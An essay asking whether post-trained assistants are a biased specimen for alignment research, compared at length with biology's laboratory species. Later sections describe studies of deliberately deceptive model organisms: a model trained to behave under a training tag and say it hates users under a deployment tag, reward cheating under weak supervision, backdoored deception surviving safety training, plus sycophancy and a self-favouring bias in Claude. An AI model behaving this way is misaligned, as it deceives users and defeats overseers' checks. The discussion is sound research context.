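# Are Chat-Tuned Models the Right Model Organisms for Alignment Research?

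## Base models, assistants and the charge of bias

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. This phase, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues any text it receives. Developers then adjust the base model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. This second phase, called post-training, produces an assistant, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

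Alignment research examines whether AI systems act as their makers and users intend, why they sometimes don't, and what might prevent such failures. Its experiments on language models mostly use assistants, the models people usually interact with. But developers have already trained these models further to change their behaviour, so conclusions about assistants may not hold for the base models they were built from, or for systems trained differently. Biologists have had a similar argument about their reliance on fruit flies, mice and a few other laboratory species.

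### How a base model becomes an assistant

Pretraining starts with text, most of it from the web. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers in other fields, lists the usual sources: web pages from the nonprofit archive Common Crawl, computer code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, from an online course on post-training, puts the amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position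 t. The formula has no term for truth or for usefulness to a reader.

The lecture also shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It supplied the name George W. Bush, then continued the pattern, adding that "the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush" and that John McCain was a senator for Arizona. The course textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the response to the same opening from Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model: "George W. Bush was the president of the United States in 2006", followed by the dates of his two terms. Both outputs name Bush, but the assistant's reads as a reply to someone who wanted an answer, while the base model's reads as part of a longer document.

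The kind of document a base model produces depends on the prompt and on the training text. In the University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026), the base version of Ministral 3 8B was given the instruction "List three causes of World War I" and produced a page from a homework-help website, with user names and timestamps.

A base model can still be made to answer questions simply by laying out the prompt as a conversation. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A base model may well follow it with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, as in a quiz. If the prompt instead labels the question as a user's and ends with a label for the assistant's reply, the model will fill in the right answer, and will then write the user's next question too. This layout of labelled turns is called the chat format.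 Developers train assistants in this format and people use it to query them, usually without seeing the labels, because the software adds them.

Post-training makes the answering habit permanent and gives it a particular style. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, divides post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a much smaller set of example conversations, so that the model learns what a good reply looks like. In preference training, people or other models compare several replies to the same prompt and mark the better ones. In the classic version, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant towards replies that score well. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a program instead of a judge where the answer can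 be checked automatically, as with a sum or a piece of code.

OpenAI used demonstrations and comparisons of this kind to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that human raters preferred the output of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to that of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the procedure "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because post-training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining and so had little room to teach the model anything new.

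That reason is weaker now. Lambert shows an estimate by the firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's dispositions have changed, so the estimate does not establish that post-training now creates new traits. But nobody can rule that out just by arguing that post-training is a small part of training.

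### What alignment researchers look for, and two senses of "model organism"

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2023), a group at Anthropic wanted to know how likely any alignment failure is, what causes it and what would reduce it. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with the researcher Owain Evans, describes a subtle failure from his work. Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned perhaps investing in Anthropic, Claude's developer, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. The worry extends beyond the present Claude, since future systems will make decisions with much higher stakes and will have to be far more reliable. The behaviour alone does not show its cause, which might be pretraining text, in which people often speak well of their employers, or a post-training phase that gave Claude its connection to Anthropic.

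The phrase "model organism" appears often in this work, with two meanings. The older one comes from biology. The Big Biology podcast episode *Life in the lab* quotes a 2011 definition by the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli: model organisms are non-human species that scientists study extensively in the hope that the results will apply to other organisms, particularly more complex ones. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and ask which network should be the field's *Drosophila*. Ideally it would be open source, cheap to use and representative of many systems, and others could repeat its training from public data. Researchers have not agreed on one. Some have used GPT-2, and *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports a study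 that used Pythia-14M, a very small base model, as a "model organism" to develop an experimental protocol.

Since 2023, alignment researchers have also used "model organism" for a model deliberately trained to show a fault so that they can study it. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, compared this to scientists creating an example of a disease in laboratory mice. The 2023 proposal describes one such model. Its trainers would reward helpful and harmless replies, but every conversation would open with an instruction to tell the user that the AI hates them, and a tag would mark the conversation as training or deployment. They would then test whether the trained model behaves well under the training tag and follows the instruction under the deployment tag.

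Other deliberately altered models have harmless quirks. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models on eight false facts about baking cakes, among other things, to see whether interpretability tools could detect what they had planted.

The charge of bias concerns whether assistants are good model organisms in the biologist's sense, a standard object of study. It also applies to the deliberately faulty models, because researchers currently make them by fine-tuning an existing post-trained model, according to Szablewski and colleagues. The usual specimen is therefore an assistant with a fault added. The term "base model" can obscure this. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses it for whatever model an experiment started from, which in one case was gemma-2-2b-it. The "it" stands for instruction-tuned,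 so in the stricter usage this model is an assistant.

### The charge as an argument

Set out in full, the charge has four premises:

1. Most alignment research examines assistants.
2. Post-training adds, removes or masks the traits that researchers examine.
3. Researchers extend their findings to language models in general, or to future systems.
4. Comparison with base models would expose errors that the study of assistants alone conceals.

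Therefore, what the field learns about language models is biased.

Only a count could show whether most researchers study assistants, and the result will differ between branches of the field. Interpretability researchers, for example, have made heavy use of GPT-2 and Pythia, which are both base models.

The premise about post-training needs more care, because training may mask a trait without removing it. A masked trait is still in the network, where an unusual prompt or further training might bring it out, and a safety test in the ordinary chat format could miss it.

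In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) writes that interpretability researchers study particular models but want to make claims that hold across models, and that they have no clear principles for deciding what a representative sample of language models would be. He points to a precedent in cognitive science, where English speakers from Western, industrialised countries have long been overrepresented among the people studied. Researchers who work on deliberately misaligned models also want their findings to generalise. The Anthropic group expected that future models might fail in different ways from their laboratory examples, but still hoped to learn general lessons about the causes of failure. Wang and colleagues observe that testing interpretability methods on such models assumes that they sufficiently resemble deployed ones.

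"Bias" here can have its statistical meaning of systematic error. Suppose a trait has average strength *a* among assistants and *b* among base models, and that assistants make up a share *w* of the models a claim is about. The true average is *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*. A researcher who has measured only assistants reports *a*, which is off by (1 − *w*)(*a* − *b*). Testing more assistants does not reduce this error.

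It is zero if post-training has not changed the average strength of the trait (*a* = *b*) or if the claim is only about assistants like those in the sample (*w* = 1). Someone who cares only about today's products can therefore answer this part of the charge by saying that their claim covers only such assistants. This answer is weaker for future systems, even if all of them are assistants, because their post-training may differ from today's as much as today's differs from the InstructGPT recipe.

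The last premise calls for comparing a base model with the assistant made from it on the same task. If both show a trait, post-training did not create it, though it may have strengthened it. If only the assistant shows the trait, post-training is the obvious explanation, but the prompt may have failed to bring the trait out of the base model. Contamination further complicates the comparison for recent base models. Their pretraining text can include chatbot transcripts and writing about AI assistants, so they may have picked up some of an assistant's habits.

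### Three errors the charge could mean

"Biased" could still refer to at least three different problems, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The first error, wrong origin, is crediting post-training with something that pretraining supplied. For example, *Base LLMs refuse too* found that fine-tuning models to refuse harmful requests had often only strengthened mechanisms already present in the base model, although it had started from the assumption that fine-tuning taught them to refuse. Restricting claims to assistants does not prevent this error, because it concerns the cause of a trait, not how widely the trait occurs. Someone who wants to prevent a fault but is wrong about its origin will change the wrong phase of training.

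Wrong scope means mistaking an assistant's trait for a trait of all language models. Suppose a researcher asks several assistants for a random number between 1 and 10, hundreds of times each, and gets 7 far more often than chance allows. The researcher can soundly conclude that these assistants favour 7. But if the corresponding base models spread their choices more evenly, it would be wrong to conclude that language models cannot produce random numbers. The formula above measures this error, which can make language models in general look better or worse than they are.

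Omission means missing a trait because the models under study do not display it. The Understanding AI article describes a test in which the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given 143 words from a recent piece by Timothy B. Lee, a colleague of the article's writer. The model identified Lee as the author, although it was older than the piece. Predicting how a text continues is easier with some idea of who wrote it, so pretraining favors this skill. An assistant might decline to guess or politely summarize the passage, and a researcher who had tested only that assistant would have no reason to suspect that the skill existed. Omission is the hardest of these errors for researchers to notice in their own work, because a false claim about origin or scope can be checked against a base model once it is written down, but nobody has a reason to run that comparison for a trait they have never seen.

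## How laboratory species shaped and narrowed biological theory

Biologists have argued for decades about whether relying on a few convenient species has distorted their view of life. Earth has some nine million species, and critics in Quanta Magazine (2016) complain that researchers concentrate on about seven animals and miss much interesting biology. This complaint resembles the charge against assistants, but it is older, and biologists now have case histories, counts of papers and grants, and a direct comparison of laboratory mice with the patients they were meant to represent.

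### From the right animal to the standard animal

In 1929 the Danish physiologist August Krogh gave the reason that biologists still cite most often for their choice of species. For a large number of problems, he wrote, there will be "some animal of choice, or a few such animals" that makes the problem convenient to study. He and Christian Bohr had used the tortoise to study breathing because its windpipe divides high in the neck, which let them examine each lung separately. Neurophysiologists later chose the squid because one of its nerve fibres is thick enough for them to control the voltage across its membrane. *Biologists should embrace Earth's biodiversity as a library of solutions* (Gallant, 2025) explains that a convenient species, in this sense, has an exaggerated or specialised version of the process in question, which makes the process easier to see. The species does not have to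 be typical of other animals, easy to keep or well supplied with research tools.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), fruit flies, rats and mice became experimental animals early in the twentieth century, mostly for work on basic processes such as heredity. The Wistar Institute in Philadelphia standardised its rats in 1906. To standardise a strain, breeders mate close relatives for many generations until the animals are almost genetically identical. If treated and untreated animals from such a strain then differ, genetic differences are unlikely to be the reason, and other laboratories can order the same strain to repeat the work. Researchers had used guinea pigs to study epilepsy as early as 1899, but rats and mice gradually replaced them.

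Biologists also began to draw broader conclusions from these animals. Early fly geneticists compared *Drosophila melanogaster*, the common laboratory fruit fly, with its near relatives. From the 1950s, molecular biologists increasingly treated it as a guide to quite different species, because they expected the basic machinery of life to be much the same in all species.

Stock centres and shared databases grew up around the favoured species. The centres keep living strains and send them to laboratories on request, and the databases collect findings about each species. Ankeny and Leonelli (2010) reserve the term "model organism" for species that scientists have standardised for integrative, comparative research, and use "experimental organism" for the much larger class of all organisms used in experiments. In 2000 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research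 in the United States, published an official list of model organisms: the mouse, the rat, the fruit fly, the zebrafish, the frog *Xenopus*, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a social amoeba and budding yeast. It added more species over the next few years. An internal NIH study later found that projects on model organisms won grants at a higher rate than NIH applications as a whole.

Concentrating on a few species led to important discoveries. Biologists traced the complete lineage of cells in *C. elegans*, and studying the same worm led them to apoptosis, or programmed cell death. *How the Choice of Experimental Organism Matters* (Burian, 1993) uses the fruit fly to show that accumulated knowledge could even turn a bad choice of animal into a good one. Embryologists of the 1920s to 1960s wanted large, transparent eggs that divide into visibly distinct cells. Fly eggs are small and have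 a tough, opaque coat, and their first hundred or so nuclei share a single cell before any walls form between them. Then molecular biologists learned to mark individual molecules inside the egg and to inactivate the genes that produce them. They could combine these techniques with decades of fly genetics, and the fly became a preferred animal for studying development, a change that took at least thirty years.

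The episode also explains why researchers rarely switch species. A new species takes years to bring under experimental control and may lead nowhere, while every paper about an established one makes the next experiment easier to plan and interpret. Burian finds this caution understandable in individual scientists, but he wants a field to include some who will take the risk.

A laboratory animal can change the question a scientist studies. In the 1930s the French geneticist Philippe L'Héritier kept large fly populations in cages to study how mutations persist. To count the flies, he knocked them out with carbon dioxide, spread them on a photographic plate and counted their images. In some populations the gas killed a substantial share of the flies. L'Héritier found that they inherited this sensitivity from their mothers, and not through the chromosomes. After about twenty years, he traced it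 to an infectious agent present in most fly populations. He had started in population genetics and ended up studying inheritance through the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus. Biology gained from this shift, but a geneticist working with a different animal would have had no reason to make it.

### Why a convenient sample is a biased one

Jessica Bolker argued in *Model systems in developmental biology* (1995) that biology's standard species were an unrepresentative sample as well as a small one. Biologists typically picked these species because they were smaller, simpler and faster growing than people or trees (Marshall and colleagues, 2017). Bolker pointed out that species with such practical advantages tend to share other traits too, because the traits are correlated through evolution. Developmental biologists had ended up with a sample tilted towards species whose development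 is rapid and highly canalised, where "canalised" means that embryos reach the same form despite differences in their genes or surroundings.

This is a problem because these biologists study development itself. Someone who works only on species with uniform embryos will seldom see temperature or diet alter how an embryo develops, and could easily conclude that such influences matter little in general. Bolker thought this bias affected which data biologists collected, how they interpreted them, and which aspects of development they considered important.

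Suppose a group of animals has 1,000 species, 100 of which develop fast. The species also differ in how early each embryonic cell's fate, such as muscle or nerve, is fixed.

| | Species | Fix cell fates early | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast developers | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Slow developers | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 26% |

A biologist who samples only fast-developing species will report that about 80% of species fix cell fates early, when the true figure is 26%. In the notation used earlier for assistants and base models, *a* is 0.8, *b* is 0.2 and *w* is 0.1, so the error is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percentage points. Examining all 100 fast species would leave the error unchanged. A random sample of ten species from the full thousand would typically be off by about 14 points.

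The error arises only when the reason for choosing a species is linked to the trait under study. If only 26 of the 100 fast developers fixed their cell fates early, and the same share of the slow ones did, the convenient sample would give the right answer. So the error is no reason to distrust everything biologists have learned from flies. The genetic code, for example, is almost the same in all living things, and a species' speed of development has no obvious bearing on it. Even here, Burian lists exceptions. Certain single-celled ciliates, and the mitochondria inside cells, translate parts of the code differently, and biologists had to study those systems to find this out.

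Evidence from real species partly supports Bolker. Early development in *C. elegans* is not representative of roundworms, let alone of animals. *Evolution of developmental decisions* compares closely related sea urchins that develop in different ways. The steps by which their embryos set up axes, allot cell lineages and fold into layers had all changed readily, though biologists had thought evolution could hardly alter them. Such cases show that the standard species can mislead, but they don't show how often, because biologists went looking for animals that differed.

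Inbreeding in the laboratory also removes genetic variation, and controlled conditions remove much of the environmental variation found in the wild. Farris (2020), in *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms*, points out that such laboratory lines are a poor guide to how a mechanism works in nature, where variation is normal. Some medical researchers now re-expose laboratory mice to microbes to make them better models for humans.

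Intervention can also improve a model, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Developmental Biology* describes as largely overlooked. Researchers make "humanised" mice by breeding animals with suppressed immune systems and giving them human cells or tissues. These mice are less natural than wild ones but more informative for some questions about human immunity. So whether a modified specimen is a bad model depends on whether the modification affects the trait being studied, and in which direction.

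### Organisms that misled

Burian recalls three cases in which an unlucky choice of organism misled biologists. After working out his laws of inheritance in peas, Gregor Mendel tested them in hawkweed, *Hieracium*, to try to convince the botanist Carl von Nägeli that they held generally. Hawkweeds often set seed without fertilisation, so the offspring are copies of the mother, and Mendel's crosses did not show the patterns he had found in peas. Burian thinks this failure surely made Mendel's work less likely to gain wide attention at once.

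The evening primrose, *Oenothera*, misled biologists in the opposite direction. In the first decade of the twentieth century, Hugo de Vries used it to support mutationism, the theory that new species arise in sudden jumps. His plants did produce striking new forms, but painstaking work on their cells showed that this was because *Oenothera* chromosomes form rings and carry balanced lethal mutations, which upset the usual Mendelian pattern.

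The parasitic roundworm *Ascaris* gave similar support, for a time, to August Weismann's theory of inheritance, which held that kinds of body cell differ because each receives a different part of the hereditary material. Theodor Boveri saw something very like this in *Ascaris*. The chromosomes stay whole in the cells that will produce eggs and sperm, but in the other cells they break up, and different cell lines receive different pieces. Boveri's observations were correct, but chromosomes don't break up this way in most animals.

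Repeating the experiments would not have exposed any of these errors. A second laboratory with the same primroses, for example, would have found the same odd forms. Results from a peculiar organism can be reliable without applying to others, and only knowledge of other organisms reveals the peculiarity. Burian supposes that there must be "a huge number" of such cases, but he also admits that scientists and historians prefer to discuss successes. Nobody knows how often a choice of organism has misled biologists.

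Molecular biologists generalized too confidently from the bacterium *E. coli*. After they had worked out how it switches its genes on and off, Jacques Monod quipped that what is true for *E. coli* is true for the elephant. But cells with a nucleus, including an elephant's, package and control their genes so differently that bacteria are a poor model of their gene regulation.

The choice of organism can also make an experiment fail. In the late 1940s, one biologist transplanted nuclei from specialised adult cells into emptied sea urchin eggs to test whether those nuclei could still produce every type of cell, but the eggs rejected them. A few years later, very similar experiments worked in frogs. If biologists had studied only sea urchins, they might have mistaken a peculiarity of the sea urchin egg for a limit on what the nucleus can do.

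Psychologists had their own dispute, about the rat. In his 1949 presidential address to a division of the American Psychological Association, Frank Beach complained that comparative psychology, which was supposed to compare species, had shrunk into the study of one. He published the address the next year as "The Snark Was a Boojum", after the Lewis Carroll poem in which a hunter finds the wrong creature and vanishes. Beach called the dependence on rats a historical accident and argued that it kept complex behaviour out of view. Even if all the rat experiments were sound, psychologists could not learn from them about behaviour that rats don't show. His address prompted others to check whether the complaint still holds, and in every decade since, at least one researcher has counted the species in the field's main journal.

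### The mouse and the patient

The cases so far rest on hindsight, but Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) directly tested a laboratory species, the mouse, in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*. They did so because nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs meant to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients had all failed.

The researchers measured which genes became more or less active in white blood cells after an injury. The human data came from 167 patients with severe trauma, 244 with burns, and four healthy volunteers who had received a low dose of endotoxin, a bacterial poison. The mouse data came from standard laboratory versions of the same three conditions, each with 16 treated animals and 16 controls. They selected the genes whose activity had changed strongly in the humans, found 4,918 with a measured counterpart in mice, and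 compared how well the changes matched between the two species.

Changes in gene activity matched closely between human trauma and human burns. The R², which runs from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.91, and 97% of the genes changed in the same direction. Between humans and mice, the R² was never above 0.09, and only 47% to 63% of genes changed in the same direction, where chance would give 50%. Gene activity also returned to normal within hours or a few days in the mice, but stayed disturbed for months in patients.

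Two years later Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same data. They considered only genes whose expression changed significantly in both species. Of these, 77% to 93% changed in the same direction, and the rank correlations were between 0.43 and 0.68.

Another invented example shows how both groups could have calculated correctly. Suppose that 100 genes respond to injury in patients. In mice, 30 of them also respond, 25 in the same direction as in patients, while the other 70 barely change, moving slightly up or down by chance. The agreement is 60% across all 100 genes, because about 35 of the 70 match by chance, but 83% across the 30 that respond in both species. The second method leaves out every gene that fails to respond in mice, and those failures matter most to someone who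 wants to predict what will happen in a patient.

Seok and colleagues chose genes by the human response, which could have biased the comparison against mice. They checked this by starting from the genes that responded in mice, and the match between the different mouse conditions hardly improved. They also acknowledged as a weakness that their patients had burns over a median 53% of the body and the mice over only 25%, because no available method would keep more badly burned mice alive. Mice are also far more resistant to endotoxin than people are. A dose about a millionth of what kills most mouse strains can send a person into shock. Some of the mismatch between the species may therefore reflect milder injury in the mice.

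Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016) published a third analysis of the data in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research*. They grouped all the measured genes into the pathways that govern inflammation and tested whether the pathways active in one study predicted those active in another. The match was significant in 96% of comparisons between two human studies, 57% of those between a human and a mouse study, and only 47% of those between two mouse studies. Mice injected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* resembled most groups of patients well, but mice given a bacterial toxin through a stomach tube did not resemble them at all.

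That is the most useful of the three results, because it shifts the question from "the mouse" to particular experiments on mice. Seok and colleagues were right that researchers could not assume the resemblance, but they generalised too quickly from several models to the species, which is also an error of scope. The drug trials are weaker evidence than they seem, since a treatment can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with mice. Sepsis, for instance, begins with excessive inflammation and later suppresses immunity, so a drug that reduces inflammation may be the wrong one by the time a patient receives it.

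### Has biology really narrowed?

*The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* (Peirson and colleagues, 2017) found that the variety of organisms in biomedical papers had grown substantially since 1975, although critics often describe a field in which a few species crowd out the rest. The result surprised Peirson, who wrote about the project in *New research in BioEssays about organism choice in biomedical science* (2017). He had used software to recognise the names of organisms in a sample of 817,239 publications. The share of publications in which model organisms appeared fell from about 26–28% in the 1980s to about 21–22% in the 2010s.

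The same study also partly supports the critics. Growth in the diversity of species studied slowed in the 1990s, and Peirson suspects that changes in funding caused the slowdown. NIH-funded research may also use a considerably narrower range of species than biomedical research in general.

Farris found a very different trend in one American field. She counted 200 US National Science Foundation (NSF) grants for work on nervous systems and behaviour in 1997 and 70 in 2017. The share that went to four species with advanced genetic tools (the mouse, zebrafish, fruit fly and *C. elegans*) rose from 17% to almost 28%. Those percentages imply about 34 awards in 1997 and 20 in 2017, so the four species gained share only because support for everything else fell faster. Insect research also shifted towards *Drosophila* in publications. American laboratories published 53 papers in this field on *Drosophila*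 and 28 on all other insects in 1997, compared with 106 and 16 in 2017.

Farris found that publications shifted toward a few species before grants did. She concludes that researchers, rather than funders, began the shift, perhaps with encouragement from journal editors and reviewers, when new tools for altering genes made those species much more attractive. Funders and employers then reinforced it. She warns that some scientists now choose their questions to suit the animal, and that questions that don't suit it may never get asked.

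These findings are compatible. Peirson and colleagues covered all of biomedicine, while Farris focused on one specialty in one country and found no significant decline outside the United States in papers on other insects or other fish. Diversity can also rise while research stays concentrated, because a field can add hundreds of species, each in a paper or two, while most of its papers still concern a few familiar ones. According to a 2014 count reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, non-model species appeared in only 25% of the articles published in *Genetics* in 2010 but supplied 75% of the diversity. Model organisms did not take over biology as a whole. Particular fields may still depend too much on particular species, but critics have to make that case field by field.

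### Matching the organism to the question

Few biologists propose giving up flies and mice. Gallant wants researchers to return to Krogh's principle of picking the species that suits the problem. He cites the Gila monster, a lizard that keeps its blood sugar steady through long fasts. Diabetes researchers studied it for that reason and obtained exendin-4, now a treatment for type 2 diabetes.

He thinks the obstacles are institutional. Students learn on the standard species, databases and animal facilities are designed for them, and the people who work on them dominate the panels that award grants. He recommends training that starts from the question "What's the right organism for this problem?", research centres that can house many kinds of animal, funding set aside for new species, and databases that work for any organism. He doesn't want a longer official list, because that would only give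 more species the same privileged status.

Other biologists would choose new species for the comparisons they allow. One suggestion is to study close relatives of a standard species, as with the sea urchins, so that any difference is easier to see against what the species share. In evo-devo, the study of how development evolves, Jenner and Wills (2007, *The choice of model organisms in evo-devo*) call for choosing species carefully because resources are limited. They also warn against picking a species as a stand-in for the common ancestor just because its lineage branched off early, since that lineage has had as long to change as any other. Bolker (2014, *Model species in evo-devo*) sees standard and newer species as complementary, and holds that how much researchers can learn from a model depends heavily on the question.

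Much of this applies outside biology. When a field builds shared tools around one kind of specimen, that specimen becomes easier to study than any other, whether or not the original reasons for choosing it still apply. Repeating an experiment on the same kind of specimen also fails to reveal how that specimen is unusual. And Bolker's bias will appear wherever the reason for choosing a specimen is connected to the trait under study. That connection may be closer for assistants than it was for embryos. Fast growth affects how an embryo develops as a side effect, whereas developers directly train assistants to refuse, to agree or disagree, and to describe themselves in certain ways, and alignment researchers then measure these same behaviors.

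The analogy between laboratory species and language models is weaker for ancestry. Biologists can extrapolate from mice to people partly because both descend from a species that lived some 85 million years ago, and a family tree shows which animals are more closely related. Language models from different developers may have no common ancestor, only similar designs and overlapping training text. But an assistant's immediate ancestor is its base model, and where the developer has released that model, researchers can run the same test on both, which biologists cannot do with the extinct ancestor of mice and people.

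## What a studied model is taken to represent

A laboratory species may represent some things well and others badly, so biologists cannot judge it as a model until they know what they want it to represent. In *What's so special about model organisms?*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) distinguish an organism's target, the phenomenon researchers use it to study, from its scope, the range of other organisms to which they extend the result. When Marcello Malpighi examined frog lungs in the seventeenth century, his target was respiration and his scope was mammals. Frog lungs are much simpler than mammal lungs, but they look similar and have a comparable basic structure, which gave him some reason to extend his findings to mammals. Frogs would have been useless for studying how an embryo grows in the womb.

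Bolker (2009), in *Exemplary and Surrogate Models*, distinguishes two roles for an organism. Biologists study an exemplar as a typical member of a larger group, such as zebrafish to learn how vertebrates develop. A surrogate takes the place of something they cannot easily study directly, as rats and mice do for people in medical research. Bolker argues that the two roles call for different criteria and permit different conclusions. An exemplar should be typical of its group, while a surrogate has to match the thing it replaces in the respect under study and may be unusual in every other way. Humanised mice, for example, are poor exemplars of mice but can be good surrogates for patients.

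Ankeny and Leonelli object in *Model Organisms* (2020) that standard laboratory species often play both roles, and that Bolker's terms focus attention on humans rather than the many other species these organisms represent. The objection is fair for flies and worms, but the distinction is still useful for language models because researchers use the same few assistants to support claims that differ widely in scope.

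### Three ways to use an assistant

To study sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, researchers might ask an assistant factual questions, object to its correct answers and count how often it gives in. The target of this experiment is always sycophancy, but its scope can vary widely.

| What the assistant stands for | Claim | Evidence needed beyond the experiment |
|---|---|---|
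| Itself, as a product | This assistant often gives in | None, if the test resembles real use |
| Language models, as an exemplar | Language models often give in | Similar results across a fair sample of models |
| Later systems, as a surrogate | Stronger systems will often give in | A reason to expect the same cause to operate in them |

The charge of bias largely doesn't apply to a claim about a product, but a claim about language models in general requires that models be alike, and testing more assistants may not show that they are. Assistants from ten companies might all give in to users because every company trained its assistant on ratings from people who liked agreeable replies. The matching results would then be much better evidence about that kind of post-training than about language models in general. To support the general claim, the sample would have to include models without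 such training, and base models are the obvious candidates.

Surrogates for later systems pose a harder problem. Medical researchers can compare mice with patients, but nobody can compare today's assistants with systems that do not exist yet, so predictions about those systems have to rest on what causes a trait. If raters' preferences make assistants sycophantic, and developers keep using such ratings, researchers have reason to expect sycophancy in later models too. They lose that reason if developers switch to rewards from programs that check answers. Mistakes about a trait's origin can therefore lead to wrong predictions. Someone who attributes a trait to post-training when it came from pretraining will expect it to vanish when the post-training changes.

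*On model organisms 1* (2026), a post by a researcher at the alignment group Arcadia Impact, distinguishes between studying a production model to infer how language models behave in general, studying a model with a specific intervention to prove what the intervention does, and studying a model with a specific property. An experiment that is sound for one of these purposes can be worthless for another.

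### What could justify the step from one model to another

Common descent gives biologists much of their justification for extrapolating from a model organism to other species, but Ankeny and Leonelli point out in their book that each particular extrapolation still needs evidence. When biologists adopted today's standard species, they mostly lacked the genome sequences to check how closely those species resembled other animals, and they relied on what Ankeny and Leonelli call a promissory note. Sequencing later showed that many genes of the fruit fly and of *C. elegans* differ greatly from the corresponding genes in mammals.

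The book's main test of a model organism is whether the scientists who use it find it plausible. In a 2022 review of the book, Bolker objected that whether knowledge from one species holds for another depends on how well their biological characteristics match, not on how well researchers believe they match. Her objection applies equally to an assistant that becomes the standard specimen because it is convenient. *How to choose your research organism*, by Dietrich, Ankeny and colleagues, lists twenty criteria that biologists weigh when they choose a species, including ease of supply, cost, previous use and support from colleagues. Only two of the twenty, comparative potential and translational potential, directly concern how widely the results will apply beyond the species studied.

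An assistant is descended from its base model, but between unrelated model families the best substitute for descent is a shared cause, such as the same training objective, overlapping text or similar rewards. The biological parallel is convergent evolution, in which similar pressures give unrelated animals similar features. An octopus and a human both have eyes with a lens, but the eyes develop differently and their retinas face opposite ways. Similarly, two language models might behave alike after similar training while the computations inside them differ. Shared pressures could therefore support a claim about behaviour without supporting one about mechanisms, which would require examining the internals of both models.

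### The case for building misaligned models

Deliberately misaligned models are the hardest test of the surrogate use, because their makers want to learn about systems that may not exist for years. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, the 2023 proposal by Evan Hubinger and others, focused mainly on models that perform well in training so that developers will deploy them, and then pursue a different goal, and on models that behave well under supervision but cheat for reward where supervision is weak. The proposal was motivated by the lack of evidence at the time, when there was almost no strong empirical evidence for either. A model that was good at deception would also hide the evidence, so the group wanted to begin with models they knew were deceptive because they had made them that way.

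The proposal ranks demonstrations by their realism. In the least realistic, researchers train or prompt a model to misbehave, which shows only that it can. At the next level, the misbehavior appears without direct instruction, but in a setting chosen to encourage it. At the third, it appears in ordinary training of the kind developers use for assistants. In the most realistic, it appears even though the trainers tried to prevent it. The group planned to start with heavy help, which they called "spoonfeeding", and then remove it step by step. The amount of help still needed would indicate how far the model was from failing without it.

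They also wanted to test remedies and find out which conditions make a failure more likely, such as how often the trainers had rewarded the wrong behaviour or how much the model knew about its own situation. If standard training with human feedback removed the deception from every such model, that would be evidence that this kind of deception is unlikely to arise in practice, though the group did not expect that result. Wang and colleagues cite the 2024 follow-up by Hubinger and others, in which planted deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training. That result shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

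Some commenters were sceptical of the proposal on this point. One argued that experiments with any spoonfeeding reveal little about what a model would do without it. Another answered with a thought experiment about a model trained on perfectly marked, very easy mathematics problems. The model could fit this data equally well by answering every question as well as it can or by answering as a twelve-year-old would, with a twelve-year-old's mistakes on harder problems. Which policy it learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning which solutions training favours when several fit the data. Researchers could measure this bias by training the model to answer like the twelve-year-old and recording how much pressure it takes. If *A* is the good policy and *B* the bad one, the ratio *P*(*A*)/*P*(*B*) before that training indicates how much pressure is needed to make *B* as likely as *A*.

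The sceptic replied that such a test measures what a model can do and what the training data allowed, rather than what the model is inclined to do. Resistance to training does seem informative, as the thought experiment suggests, but the measurement is specific to the model tested. A base model and an assistant might need very different amounts of training pressure to change, and a later system might differ from both.

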